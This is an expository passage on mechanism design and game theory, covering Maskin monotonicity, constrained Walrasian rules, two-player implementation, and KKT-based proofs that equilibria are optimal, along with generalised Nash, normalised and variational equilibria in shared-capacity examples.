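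The same reasoning shows that value maximisation with payments is monotonic when utility is value minus payment. Let vᵢ(x) be the value that player i gets from allocation x. An outcome consists of an allocation x and payments t₁, …, tₙ, and it is optimal if x maximises total value. Suppose an outcome is optimal under v and does not fall in any player's ranking when the values change from v to w.

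Take any other feasible allocation y. For each player i, find the payment sᵢ that makes y exactly as good as the original outcome under v:

sᵢ = tᵢ + vᵢ(y) − vᵢ(x).

Since the original outcome does not fall, player i likes y with payment sᵢ no more than x with payment tᵢ under w:

wᵢ(y) − sᵢ ≤ wᵢ(x) − tᵢ.

Substituting for sᵢ gives

wᵢ(y) − wᵢ(x) ≤ vᵢ(y) − vᵢ(x).

So moving from x to y adds no more to player i's value under w than it did under v. Summing over all players gives

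Σᵢ wᵢ(y) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x) ≤ Σᵢ vᵢ(y) − Σᵢ vᵢ(x) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because x maximises total value under v. Since y could be any feasible allocation, x also maximises total value under w. With three or more players, Maskin's theorem then guarantees a mechanism that fully implements the optimum.

The payments need not be large. When the valuations are concave and the feasible set is convex, an allocation that no small change can improve is optimal. We therefore need to apply the argument only to allocations y close to x, which requires only slightly higher or lower payments.

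No one has to pay in equilibrium, because the derivation works for any fixed payments, including zero. The planner can therefore aim for the optimal allocation with no payments and use payments only to let a dissenter break a false consensus, as user 1 does by offering 20.

However, a planner who wants a particular payment rule as well as an optimal allocation must test the two together. In the second-price auction with values of 10 and 5, suppose the planner wants bidder 1 to get the item and pay 5. If bidder 2's value drops to 3, this outcome does not fall in bidder 2's ranking, because bidder 2 now likes winning the item less. Monotonicity would require a price of 5 to remain acceptable, but the second-price rule now sets the price at 3. So no mechanism can fully implement "the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest value", although one can fully implement the efficient allocation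 if there are three or more bidders.

The inequality for each player resembles "positive association of differences", a condition for dominant strategies that Roberts introduced in 1979 and that also compares changes in value. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) recounts that Roberts studied choices among three or more alternatives, with payments and no restrictions on players' values. In that setting, the condition is necessary and sufficient for honesty to be a dominant strategy under a rule. The only such rules maximise a weighted sum of the players' values, possibly with a fixed bonus for some alternatives.

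### Competitive prices and the edge of the feasible set

A planner might want the outcome of a competitive market, where everyone faces the same prices and buys what they like best among what they can afford, and total purchases equal what is available. Economists call the rule that selects these outcomes the Walrasian rule. It is usually monotonic when everyone gets some of every good, but it may not be when an allocation lies on the boundary of the feasible set.

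Suppose the planner sells a capacity of 12 at the price that clears the market. User 1 now has the valuation 20x − x²/2, and users 2 and 3 keep their usual valuations. At a price of 8, user 1 wants all 12 units and the others want none, so user 1 pays 96.

Now let user 1's valuation rise to 22x − x²/2. Each of the 12 units is worth 2 more to user 1 than before, so any feasible outcome that was no better than getting all 12 for 96 is still no better. Monotonicity therefore requires that outcome to remain acceptable. But at a price of 8, user 1 would now like to buy 14 units, and only 12 are available. The market clears only at a price of 10, where user 1 has to pay 120.

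The failure arises because competitive demand may depend on how much a buyer values infeasible amounts. A mechanism that hands out only feasible allocations cannot offer user 1 the thirteenth unit, so it cannot detect the change. If user 1 had started with only part of the capacity, a higher marginal value would have made a slightly larger amount attractive at the old price, and the mechanism could have offered that amount.

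Hurwicz, Maskin and Postlewaite (1995), in *Feasible Nash Implementation of Social Choice*, study mechanisms that must remain feasible even though the planner does not know what the players own. The literature credits them with the repair, the constrained Walrasian rule, under which buyers choose the best bundle they can afford that does not exceed the total amount available. In the example, user 1 can then choose at most 12 units, so a price of 8 still works, as does any price up to 10. Maskin and Sjostrom describe the constrained rule as the smallest monotonic rule that includes every competitive allocation.

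The repair may reduce the planner's revenue from 120 to 96. It does not reduce total value here, because user 1 gets all 12 units at any of these prices.

Some older mechanisms by Hurwicz and by Schmeidler, in which players announce prices and quantities, avoid the problem by allowing impossible allocations outside equilibrium. But a real network could not deliver 14 units if the players failed to reach equilibrium. Postlewaite and Wettstein (1989) construct a mechanism that is feasible for every combination of messages and whose Nash equilibria give exactly the constrained Walrasian outcomes. It works even if players can misreport what they own. Tian (2002), in *Implementation of Walrasian Allocations in Economies with Infinite Dimension Commodity Spaces*, extends this kind of result to infinitely many goods and to strong equilibria.

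The designer can also ignore the boundary if no competitive allocation lies on it. Serrano's example is an economy in which every good is essential for survival and everyone starts with some of each. Every competitive allocation then gives everyone a positive amount of every good, so the ordinary Walrasian rule is implementable with three or more players.

### Two players

Maskin's mechanism relies on identifying a lone dissenter. If there are only two players and they disagree, the planner cannot tell which of them departed from the equilibrium, and so does not know whom to discourage.

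Maskin and, separately, Hurwicz and Schmeidler proved that if two players may rank the outcomes in any strict order, a weakly Pareto optimal rule can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium only if it is dictatorial. A rule is weakly Pareto optimal if it never picks an outcome when there is another that both players prefer, and dictatorial if it always picks one particular player's favourite.

Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof. For any outcome a, one of the players must be able to reach a whatever the other does. Otherwise, there is some pair of messages from which neither player can reach a by changing only their own message. If that pair produces x, it is an equilibrium when both players rank a first and x second, even though both prefer a. The same player must have this power over every outcome. If player 1 could always reach a and player 2 could always reach b, there would be no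 equilibrium when player 1 likes a best and player 2 likes b best. So one player can always get any outcome and is therefore a dictator.

This impossibility no longer holds with three or more players. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) gives the example of a "king-maker" rule, in which one player chooses which of the others will decide. This rule is efficient, non-dictatorial and implementable in Nash equilibrium.

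Two-player implementation is also possible when the planner can rule out some preferences. Moore and Repullo, and Dutta and Sen, found the exact conditions. An important part of them covers mismatched messages. Suppose a is optimal for v and a′ is optimal for w. If player 1 sends the message meant for v and player 2 sends the one meant for w, the mechanism must produce an outcome c that player 2 likes no more than a under v and player 1 likes no more than a′ under w. Otherwise, one of them would gain by causing the mismatch.

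The energy authority's problem with Alice and Bob shows how this works. Asking them which state they are in failed, but Maskin solves the problem by adding coal and nuclear power as possible outcomes. From best to worst, the two consumers rank the fuels as follows:

| | Alice | Bob | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

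Alice then chooses a row and Bob chooses a column:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: top | oil | coal |
| Alice: bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does best to choose left whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply is top, so they get oil. In state 2, Alice does best to choose bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is right, so they get gas. The coal and nuclear outcomes discourage mismatched choices. For example, in state 1 Bob could switch to right and get coal, but he prefers oil.

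A planner who can make both players worse off can satisfy this condition more easily, for example by fining both heavily or leaving the capacity idle whenever their messages do not match. Maskin and Sjostrom note that the condition holds automatically in most economic settings, so implementation with two players is then not much harder than with three. But the threat must be credible. Players who can renegotiate a wasteful outcome afterward have less to fear from it, which is a particular problem when there are only two of them.

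Without payments, implementation remains difficult even when the outcomes lie on a line. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) considers two players who must agree on a policy between 0 and 1. It proves that any Pareto optimal rule that a continuous mechanism implements in Nash equilibrium is dictatorial. A mechanism is continuous if small changes in the messages cause only small changes in the policy. The result allows a wide range of preferences, including ones with several peaks, so it does not cover a planner who knows that each player wants a policy close to some ideal point.

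Echenique and Núñez also propose a compromise rule, which fails monotonicity even for such simple preferences. They score a policy for each player by the share of all policies that the player likes no better, and choose the policy for which the lower of the two scores is highest. If the players' ideal policies are 0 and 1, the compromise is 1/2. If the second player's ideal then moves to 1/2, the policy 1/2 has not fallen in either player's ranking, so a monotonic rule would still choose it. But the compromise moves to 1/3, where both players have a score of 2/3.

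To implement this rule, Echenique and Núñez have the players move in turn. One player offers a set of policies, and the other either picks from it or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first player must choose. Only compromise outcomes arise in subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires players to respond sensibly at every stage and so rules out empty threats. When payments are available, *Price & Choose* (2022) fully implements efficient outcomes under the same equilibrium concept. Its mechanism works for two players, always balances the budget and needs neither an integer game nor quasi-linear utility.

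## Comparing the planner's and the players' optimality conditions

Once a designer has a particular set of rules, the next task is to prove that they work. The usual proof compares two sets of KKT conditions. One set describes the planner's optimum, and the other describes each player's best reply to the rest. If one allocation satisfies both sets, authors often conclude that "the equilibrium is optimal". That phrase can stand for either of two claims:

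- The optimum is an equilibrium: if an allocation solves the planner's problem, some Nash equilibrium produces it.
- Every equilibrium is optimal: if a Nash equilibrium produces an allocation, that allocation solves the planner's problem.

Each claim needs its own proof, and the two proofs use different assumptions.

### The two proofs

A proof that the optimum is an equilibrium starts from an optimal allocation and has three steps:

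1. The optimum satisfies the planner's KKT conditions with some multipliers. This step needs the conditions to be necessary for the planner.
2. Some list of messages turns those multipliers into prices at which every player's KKT conditions hold.
3. Each player's message is therefore a best reply. This step needs the conditions to be sufficient for each player.

A proof that every equilibrium is optimal runs the other way, from an arbitrary equilibrium:

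1. Each player's message satisfies that player's KKT conditions. This step needs the conditions to be necessary for each player.
2. Together, the players' conditions imply the planner's.
3. The allocation is therefore optimal. This step needs the conditions to be sufficient for the planner.

| | The optimum is an equilibrium | Every equilibrium is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's problem | KKT necessary: smooth functions and a constraint qualification | KKT sufficient: concave objective and convex feasible set |
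| Each player's problem | KKT sufficient: utility concave in the player's own message, convex set of messages | KKT necessary: utility smooth in the player's own message, constraint qualification |
| Matching step | some messages turn the planner's multipliers into the players' prices | the players' prices agree and are valid multipliers for the planner |
| Result | partial implementation | strong implementation, if an equilibrium exists |

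When valuations are smooth and concave and all constraints are linear, the planner's conditions are both necessary and sufficient for an optimum. The players' conditions may not be sufficient, because a player's utility includes the payment, and a badly chosen payment rule can make the utility non-concave even if the valuation is concave.

Matching the players' conditions to the planner's requires more than stationarity. Suppose the three users share a link with a capacity of 12, and the planner charges user 1 a price of 5 per unit, user 2 a price of 4 and user 3 a price of 3. They buy 5, 4 and 3 units, which fills the link, and each user's marginal value equals their price. But the total value is 75 instead of the optimal 76, because the planner's conditions require one multiplier for the link and the users face three. A common price can also fail. If the price is 5 for everyone, the users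 buy 5, 3 and 1 units. Their marginal values are now equal, but 3 units go unused at a positive price, which violates complementary slackness, and the total value is only 62.5.

Proving that the optimum is an equilibrium establishes only partial implementation, because it doesn't rule out other equilibria that are not optimal. Proving that every equilibrium is optimal establishes strong implementation when combined with a proof that an equilibrium exists. If the planner's problem has a solution, showing that the optimum is an equilibrium also proves existence. Full implementation follows from proving that every equilibrium is optimal and every optimum is an equilibrium.

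Some authors, including Garjani and colleagues, replace the second proof with a proof that the game has only one equilibrium. Garjani and colleagues show that the optimum is an equilibrium by substituting the optimal allocation into the agents' KKT conditions and finding a common price that satisfies them. They then need the separate uniqueness result for strong implementation, and if its proof has a gap, they have shown only partial implementation.

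### A shadow-price mechanism

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency*, study participants who must complete a task together, such as suppliers who have to deliver a fixed total amount. One participant's cost can depend on what the others do, for example because their trucks congest the same road. An administrator wants the lowest total cost and pays each participant a price per unit. If every unit counts once towards the target, the price for participant i is

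πᵢ = λ − (the marginal cost that i imposes on the others at the optimum),

where λ is the multiplier on the delivery target.

The formula follows from the planner's stationarity condition. Leaving aside i's private limits, that condition requires i's own marginal cost plus the marginal cost i imposes on the others to equal λ. Subtracting the cost imposed on the others from both sides gives i's own marginal cost equal to πᵢ, which is the stationarity condition of a participant who receives πᵢ per unit. Because each participant's cost is convex in that participant's own decision, the condition is also sufficient, so the optimum is an equilibrium.

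Xie and colleagues base their claim that every equilibrium is optimal on a uniqueness argument rather than a comparison of KKT conditions. They assume that the participants' marginal costs are "strictly monotone", which guarantees at most one solution to a variational inequality, a single condition that combines all the participants' first-order conditions. They conclude that the game has only one equilibrium, but the shared target undermines this conclusion. In their three-supplier example, each supplier has one route and one good, so the target fixes a supplier's amount once the other two have chosen, and every split that meets the target is an equilibrium under their definition. The comparison of KKT conditions therefore establishes only that the optimum is an equilibrium.

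### A microgrid equilibrium

Fakourifard, Ratnam and Liu (2026), in *Social Welfare and Equilibrium in Distributed Microgrid Prosumer Coordination*, prove both directions, but for a different kind of equilibrium. They study "prosumers", who both consume and supply electricity and have rooftop solar panels and fleets of electric vehicles. The prosumers share a local network that must keep its voltage within limits. The network's operator also has a goal that depends on everyone's total, such as keeping the power drawn from the main grid close to a target.

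The operator can turn that goal into individual prices even though it does not split into one term per prosumer. The goal depends only on the total they feed in, so one more unit from any of them changes it by the same amount. The operator can therefore add a single number to everyone's price in each time period. The full price combines the marginal cost of power from the main grid, a charge or reward for the effect on voltage limits at that location, and this common number.

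Their theorem concerns the equilibrium of a competitive market: an allocation is optimal if and only if some prices make it a competitive equilibrium. The proof follows the pattern above closely:

- From optimum to equilibrium, Slater's condition gives the planner multipliers. Each prosumer's KKT conditions are among the planner's, so they hold at the optimum, and concave payoffs make them sufficient.
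- From equilibrium to optimum, the prosumers' own constraints are linear, so their KKT conditions are necessary. Combined with market clearing, these give the planner's conditions, which are sufficient because the planner's problem is concave.

Fakourifard and colleagues label the first part "Sufficiency" and the second "Necessity". Other authors could reasonably reverse the labels, so a reader should check what each part assumes and what it concludes.

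Matching the equilibrium to the optimum is much easier here than it would be for a mechanism. The definition of competitive equilibrium already requires that all prices come from one set of multipliers, that the allocation be feasible, and that the charge for a slack voltage limit be zero. A mechanism designer has to derive these properties from the players' incentives.

They also checked the theorem numerically on a standard test network with 32 prosumers and 1,362 vehicles. They solved the planner's problem centrally, computed prices from its multipliers, and then solved each prosumer's problem separately at those prices. The two sets of power schedules differed by at most about two millionths of a kilowatt, which is good evidence that the optimum is an equilibrium. The check used only the optimal prices, so it does not test whether every equilibrium is optimal.

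The close agreement also depends on strictly concave payoffs. Without them, a prosumer may be indifferent between several schedules at the equilibrium price and pick one that differs from the planner's. The theorem would still hold, but announcing the right prices would no longer be enough to produce the right allocation. Similarly, the two users who value every unit at 5 are willing to buy any amount at a price of 5, so together they might ask for 24 units or for none.

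### Price-taking is an assumption

Both papers assume price-taking, meaning that players treat the price as fixed although their own behaviour may affect it. Fakourifard and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of equilibrium, so their theorem is not about Nash equilibrium. Xie and colleagues use a Nash equilibrium, in which participants respond to each other's quantities, but they hold prices fixed at the values computed from the optimum.

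A variant of the three-user example shows why this matters. Suppose the link has no fixed capacity, but carrying a total of X units costs X²/6, so the marginal cost is X/3. The planner charges this marginal cost as the price. If the users take the price as given, they buy 6, 4 and 2 units at a price of 4. This allocation is optimal. Its total value is 76 and its cost is 24, so its net value is 52.

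Now suppose each user knows that buying less lowers the price. User i's payment is xᵢX/3, so the stationarity condition becomes

vᵢ′(xᵢ) = X/3 + xᵢ/3.

The planner's condition does not include the last term, which is the saving that user i makes on all of its units when it buys slightly less. In the Nash equilibrium, the users buy about 4.9, 3.4 and 1.9 units, the price falls to about 3.4, and net value falls to about 50.8. All the functions are smooth and concave, so the loss comes entirely from the mismatch between the two stationarity conditions.

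The extra term shrinks as the number of users grows, because each user becomes a smaller part of the total. Price-taking is therefore a reasonable approximation for thousands of households but a poor one for three large suppliers. In the microgrid, a prosumer that feeds in more power lowers its own price by reducing the cost of imports and the shortfall from the operator's target. A large vehicle fleet would have reason to take this effect into account.

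The shadow-price mechanism is also vulnerable to misreporting. The administrator must find the optimum before setting the right prices, and that calculation uses the participants' own cost functions. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that participants may gain by misstating them. In their example, three suppliers must deliver 5 units. With honest reports, supplier 1 delivers about 2.2 units at a price of 13.5 and makes a profit of about 9.4. If supplier 1 instead reports half of its true private transport cost, the administrator assigns it 2.5 units at the same price. Xie and colleagues give its profit as 12.5, but this figure deducts the false cost. With the true cost, the profit is 10, which is still more than supplier 1 earns by reporting honestly. The misreport also raises the total cost of the task slightly, from about 47.8 to 48.

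They argue that such gains are hard to find in larger networks. In a simulation with four suppliers, one could raise its profit by slightly overstating its costs, but the other three had little to gain. When all four misreported at random, their profits did not reliably rise. The random test is weak evidence, since a supplier trying to manipulate the price would choose its false report carefully. As an alternative, they propose a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which pays each participant the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total cost. Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy, but with N participants the administrator has to solve N + 1 optimisation problems instead of one.

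Garjani and colleagues do not assume price-taking, because the agents' KKT conditions include the effect of changing their own price and quantity messages.

### Kinks in the players' payoffs

A shared goal and a concave objective do not guarantee that every equilibrium is optimal. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and each receives min(x, y). Their total payoff is concave and reaches its maximum of 2 at (1, 1). Yet every point with x = y is a Nash equilibrium, including (0, 0), where both players receive nothing. At (0.3, 0.3), for example, a player who alone chooses a higher number leaves the minimum at 0.3, and a player who chooses a lower number reduces it.

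The proof fails because min(x, y) has a kink wherever x = y. For a smooth function, the players' separate first-order conditions are the components of the planner's. If neither player can gain from a small change, the slope of such a function is zero or unfavourable in each player's direction, so no combination of small changes helps. This does not follow at a kink. Here, raising x or y alone does not raise the payoff, but raising both together does.

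In convex analysis, a function can have many slopes at a kink. Where x = y, the slopes of min(x, y) are all the pairs (s, 1 − s) with s between 0 and 1. If such a point is interior, the first player's condition holds when some pair has a zero in the first place, and (0, 1) does. The second player's condition holds because of the pair (1, 0). The players' conditions can use different pairs, but the planner's condition requires a single pair with zeros in both places, and none exists because the two entries always sum to 1.

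Kinks are harmless when each valuation depends only on the player's own allocation and everyone faces the same fixed price. If user 1 values each of the first 6 units at 10 and any further units at 0, the valuation has a kink at 6. The planner can still choose a slope for each user separately, because each valuation in the total depends on a different variable. So the checker should look for kinks in the terms that link players, including the payment rule.

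Smoothing the kink restores the theorem but may not change much in practice. The smooth concave function −ln(e^(−100x) + e^(−100y))/100 is never more than 0.007 below min(x, y). If it replaces min(x, y), each player always gains by choosing a higher number, so (1, 1) is the only equilibrium. But at (0.3, 0.3), a player who moves to 1 alone gains less than 0.007, while each would gain 0.7 if both moved to 1. If players ignore gains that small, the bad outcomes may persist.

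### Objectives that are not concave

If the planner's objective is not concave, an equilibrium can satisfy all of the planner's KKT conditions without being optimal. Suppose two players choose effort levels x and y between 0 and 1, and both receive 3xy − x − y. Effort pays off only if the other player also makes enough of it. For a fixed y, the payoff is a straight line in x, which slopes upwards if y is above 1/3 and downwards if y is below 1/3. The game therefore has three equilibria:

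| Equilibrium | Payoff to each player | For the planner |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | the optimum |
| (0, 0) | 0 | a local optimum |
| (1/3, 1/3) | −1/3 | not even a local optimum |

All three points satisfy the planner's KKT conditions. Any small joint change from (0, 0) makes both players worse off, so a planner searching only nearby would not find the improvement. At (1/3, 1/3), both players would gain by moving up together or down together, but neither gains by moving alone.

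Each player's payoff is linear in their own choice, so each player's problem is concave. The planner's problem is not concave, because the product xy links the two choices. Showing that utility is concave in each player's own message therefore does not show that total value is concave in the whole allocation. The game achieves partial implementation, because the optimum (1, 1) is an equilibrium, but it does not achieve strong implementation.

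The opposite failure occurs when a player's own problem is not concave. Suppose two users share a capacity of 12, with valuations x²/2 for user 1 and 18x − x² for user 2. User 1 values each further unit more than the last, but user 2's marginal value falls fast enough that total value is still concave, and the optimal split is (6, 6), with a total value of 90. Both marginal values are then 6, so a price of 6 satisfies everyone's stationarity condition. But buying 6 units at that price gives user 1 a utility of 18 − 36 = −18, which is the lowest it can get, and it would do better to buy nothing. No other uniform price helps, because at any price user 1 prefers either nothing or as much as possible.

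A payment rule can cause the same failure when all the valuations are concave. Garjani and colleagues state four conditions under which the optimum satisfies the agents' KKT conditions. Consider the usual three users with a capacity of 12, each of whom requests a quantity xᵢ and names a price pᵢ. The following payment for user 1, with matching formulas for the others, meets all four conditions:

t₁ = p₁(12 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) + (p₂ + p₃)x₁.

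At the optimal quantities (6, 4, 2), with everyone naming a price of 4, each user's KKT conditions hold. User 1's marginal payment is −4 + 4 + 4 = 4, which equals its marginal value, and changing p₁ alone has no effect because the link is exactly full. But if user 1 requests 7 units and names a price of 100, requests exceed capacity by 1, so the first term becomes −100, and user 1 receives a subsidy of 44 instead of paying 48. Naming a higher price would increase the subsidy.

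User 1 cannot gain by changing only the quantity or only the price, but can gain by changing both, because utility is not jointly concave in them. The conditions Garjani and colleagues use to guarantee an equilibrium require joint concavity, so they exclude this payment rule. Their proof that the optimum is an equilibrium therefore needs those conditions as well as the four that make the KKT conditions match.

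## Handling binding and non-binding constraints

A shared capacity constraint has one multiplier in the planner's problem, but in the game each player has their own multiplier for it, and these can differ. If the capacity is not fully used, the planner's multiplier and all the players' multipliers are zero. If the constraint binds, the players' optimality conditions don't require their multipliers to be equal, and the game can have many equilibria besides the optimal one.

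### Three users and one capacity

Suppose the three users choose their quantities directly and pay nothing, and the only rule is that the total may not exceed the capacity. User 1 can then take at most what users 2 and 3 leave. This is a generalised Nash game, in which each player's available choices depend on what the others choose. In an equilibrium, the players' choices are jointly feasible, and no player can gain by switching alone to another feasible choice.

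With a capacity of 30, everyone can have their preferred amount, so the only equilibrium is the optimum, (10, 8, 6).

With a capacity of 12, the users fill the link, because someone always wants any capacity that is left. Once the link is full, nobody can take more, and nobody at or below their preferred amount wants to take less. So every split of the 12 units in which nobody exceeds their preferred amount is an equilibrium. These equilibria include the optimum (6, 4, 2), which has a total value of 76, but also (10, 2, 0), which has a total value of 64.

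The users would reach (10, 2, 0) if they chose in order and each took as much as they wanted of what was left. In the reverse order, user 3 takes 6 units, user 2 takes the other 6, and user 1, who values the first units most, gets nothing. Total value is then 48, the lowest of any equilibrium.

Free choice therefore achieves only partial implementation when capacity is scarce. It achieves strong implementation only if capacity covers everyone's preferred amounts for every list of valuations the planner thinks possible.

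The generalised game also does not specify what happens if the users together request more than 12 units. A planner who turns it into a mechanism has to choose a rule for this case, and that rule can add equilibria. Suppose nobody receives anything when total requests exceed the capacity. If all three users request 12 units each, no single user can bring the total down to 12, so this is an equilibrium with a total value of zero. Kulkarni (2019), in *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*, avoids the question by studying settings where nobody can run a mechanism and the players know that the resource is finite.

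### Private multipliers

Let λᵢ be user i's own multiplier on the capacity. The KKT conditions of user i's problem are

vᵢ′(xᵢ) = λᵢ if xᵢ > 0, and vᵢ′(0) ≤ λᵢ if xᵢ = 0,

where λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 if the link is not full. The planner's conditions are the same, except that a single λ replaces λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. An equilibrium of this game is therefore optimal exactly when the three private multipliers can all take the same value.

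At (10, 2, 0), the private multipliers are 0, 6 and 6. User 1 has all it wants, so it would pay nothing for more, while user 2 would pay about 6 per unit for slightly more. User 3 has nothing, so its multiplier can be any number from 6 upwards. Total value would rise if user 1 gave up some capacity to user 2, but user 2 cannot take more until user 1 takes less, and user 1 gains nothing by taking less. A Nash equilibrium does not rule out this improvement because both users would have to change, and the equilibrium condition rules out only gains from changes by one player.

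Kulkarni interprets the private multipliers as prices that an administrator could charge to produce a particular equilibrium. Equal multipliers correspond to a uniform price, and unequal ones to prices that differ between players. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) gives the same interpretation. But nobody pays anything in the game, so no market forces push the multipliers toward equality.

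### Normalised and variational equilibria

Games with shared constraints usually have many equilibria even when everything is convex. As *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) recounts, this led Rosen to study a smaller class. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, had shown that equilibria exist in games where both payoffs and constraints may depend on everyone's choices. A normalised equilibrium is one in which the private multipliers are proportional to each other in ratios fixed in advance. For some positive weights r₁, …, rₙ,

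r₁λ₁ = r₂λ₂ = … = rₙλₙ.

If there are several shared constraints, the same weights must apply to all of them. A variational equilibrium is the special case in which all the weights are equal, so every player has the same multiplier.

The word "variational" comes from an equivalent definition. A feasible list of choices x is a variational equilibrium if, for every other feasible list y,

Σᵢ (∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ)(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0,

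where each derivative is taken at x and measures how a player's payoff responds to that player's own choice. This condition is a variational inequality. It considers changes by several players at once. At (10, 2, 0), moving one unit from user 1 to user 2 gives 0 × (−1) + 6 × 1 = 6, which is positive, so (10, 2, 0) is not a variational equilibrium.

In the three-user game, the normalised equilibrium for given weights is the allocation that maximises r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + r₃v₃. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, this is (5.2, 3.2, 3.6), the allocation that was optimal when user 3's valuation doubled. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) points out that every variational equilibrium is normalised and every normalised equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. With a capacity of 12, the three-user game has examples of each kind:

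| Allocation | Private multipliers | Total value | Kind of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 2) | 4, 4, 4 | 76 | variational |
| (5.2, 3.2, 3.6) | 4.8, 4.8, 2.4 | 74.08 | normalised, with weights 1, 1, 2 |
| (10, 2, 0) | 0, 6, at least 6 | 64 | neither |
| (0, 6, 6) | at least 10, 2, 0 | 48 | neither |

The last two are not normalised for any positive weights, because one user's multiplier is zero and the others' are not.

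*Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) states that a normalised equilibrium exists for every choice of positive weights and is unique for those weights if the players' weighted marginal payoffs satisfy a strict monotonicity condition. The three-user game meets this condition. But different weights give different equilibria, and varying the weights produces every split in which each user still wants more. So uniqueness of the normalised equilibrium does not imply that the game has only one equilibrium.

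Authors also use the terms differently. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* requires only that the multipliers at a normalised equilibrium be proportional, while *First-Order Algorithms for Nonlinear Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2022) treats "normalized" and "variational" as synonyms and requires the multipliers to be equal. Under the looser definition, a normalised equilibrium can be inefficient even in the three-user game.

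When payoffs are concave and depend only on a player's own allocation, the variational equilibria are exactly the planner's optima, because the two sets of KKT conditions are identical. Kulkarni shows this for a single resource and notes that the outcome is also the competitive equilibrium. *Peer-to-Peer Electricity Market Analysis* (Le Cadre, Jacquot and colleagues, 2018) proves it for households that trade electricity with their neighbours. The shared constraints prevent a household from buying more from a neighbour than the neighbour sells to it. Each such constraint appears in both households' problems, and its multiplier in each problem is the value that household places on the trade.

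### Whether to expect equal multipliers

The main argument for expecting a variational equilibrium is that an administrator who cannot tell the players apart can only charge them all the same price. Kulkarni concludes that the variational equilibrium is the only meaningful one among anonymous players. This argument is persuasive if someone charges a price. But Le Cadre and colleagues think it very unlikely that every pair of households in a fully decentralised market would agree on the value of a trade. They compare the resulting gap between multipliers to the spread between buying and selling prices in a market with too little trading.

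Equal multipliers can also lead to strange predictions. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) describes three cars, where car 3 benefits if car 1 gets ahead of car 2, speed is penalised, and car 2 has to stay behind car 3. One would expect car 3 to drive slowly and hold car 2 back. But if cars 2 and 3 have the same positive multiplier on the constraint between them, car 3 has to act as if it shared the harm to car 2 from being held back. It therefore speeds up and lets car 2 advance, which increases car 3's speed penalty and makes it harder for car 1 to get ahead of car 2.

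Despite this, *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) reports that assuming equal multipliers has become the standard way to solve such games, and that many works do not mention the assumption. A program that imposes equal multipliers on the three-user game returns (6, 4, 2) and never finds (10, 2, 0), so its output can support a claim of partial implementation but not of strong implementation.

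The equilibria it leaves out can be arbitrarily bad. In a version of Kulkarni's example, one user values every unit at 10 and another values every unit at 0.1. Every split of the full capacity is an equilibrium, including the one that gives everything to the second user and achieves 1% of the optimal total value. But if each extra unit always adds between α and β to total value, whoever receives it, then every equilibrium achieves at least α/β of the optimum.

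Kulkarni also considers a toll per unit, which discourages users with little interest in the resource. In the three-user game with a capacity of 12, a toll of 3 reduces the amounts that users want to 7, 5 and 3. These still exceed the capacity, so many equilibria remain, but the worst now has a total value of 73 instead of 48. A toll of 4 leaves only the optimum, and a toll of 5 is too high because it leaves capacity unused. Even a rough estimate of the right price helps the planner, as long as it isn't too high. Kulkarni allows the toll to be an inconvenience such as a delay, but a delay destroys value that a payment would only transfer. A delay equivalent to a toll of 4 would destroy 48 of the optimum's total value of 76.

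### When payoffs depend on other players' choices

Equal multipliers do not guarantee an optimum if one player's choice affects another's payoff. Suppose the link's capacity is 30 and each unit that user 1 takes creates noise that lowers user 2's payoff by 2. The users still choose (10, 8, 6), because user 1 ignores the noise and user 2 cannot reduce it. The capacity constraint does not bind, so all the multipliers are zero and therefore equal. But total value is 80, and it would be 82 if user 1 took only 8 units.

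The planner's stationarity condition for xᵢ includes the effect on everyone, while player i's includes only the effect on player i. Kulkarni proves that the two agree at every allocation exactly when each player's payoff has the form

uᵢ(x) = (total value at x) − (a term that does not depend on xᵢ).

Player i's choice must not change the sum of the other players' payoffs. This is true if each player's payoff depends only on their own allocation, or if player i's choice harms one player exactly as much as it helps another.

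If the condition fails, even a unique variational equilibrium can be very inefficient. Suppose two players share a capacity of 12. Player 1 gains 0.1 from each unit it receives. Player 2 gains 0.2 from each unit it receives and 1 from each unit player 1 receives. With equal multipliers, player 2 takes everything because it has the higher private marginal value, and total value is 2.4. Giving everything to player 1 would produce 13.2. Kulkarni uses a game of this type to show that the variational equilibrium can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal total value.

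But the condition is not necessary. Suppose each unit of traffic on a link is worth less to its user as total traffic grows, but every user always wants to send more. Suppose also that total value depends only on total traffic and rises until the link is full. Users harm each other, but every equilibrium fills the link. Every way of dividing the capacity is equally good, so every equilibrium is optimal.

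### Constraints that are slack at the optimum

If the planner's problem is concave and a constraint is slack at the optimum, deleting that constraint does not change the optimal value. Deleting it from the game, however, can hide a bad equilibrium.

Suppose two players choose numbers x and y and receive payoffs of −(x − 3)² and −(y − 3)². Player 1 must keep x ≤ 2y − 1, and player 2 must keep y ≤ 2x − 1. The optimum is (3, 3), where both players get their highest possible payoff. Both constraints are slack there, because each player could choose any number up to 5. So (3, 3) is an equilibrium.

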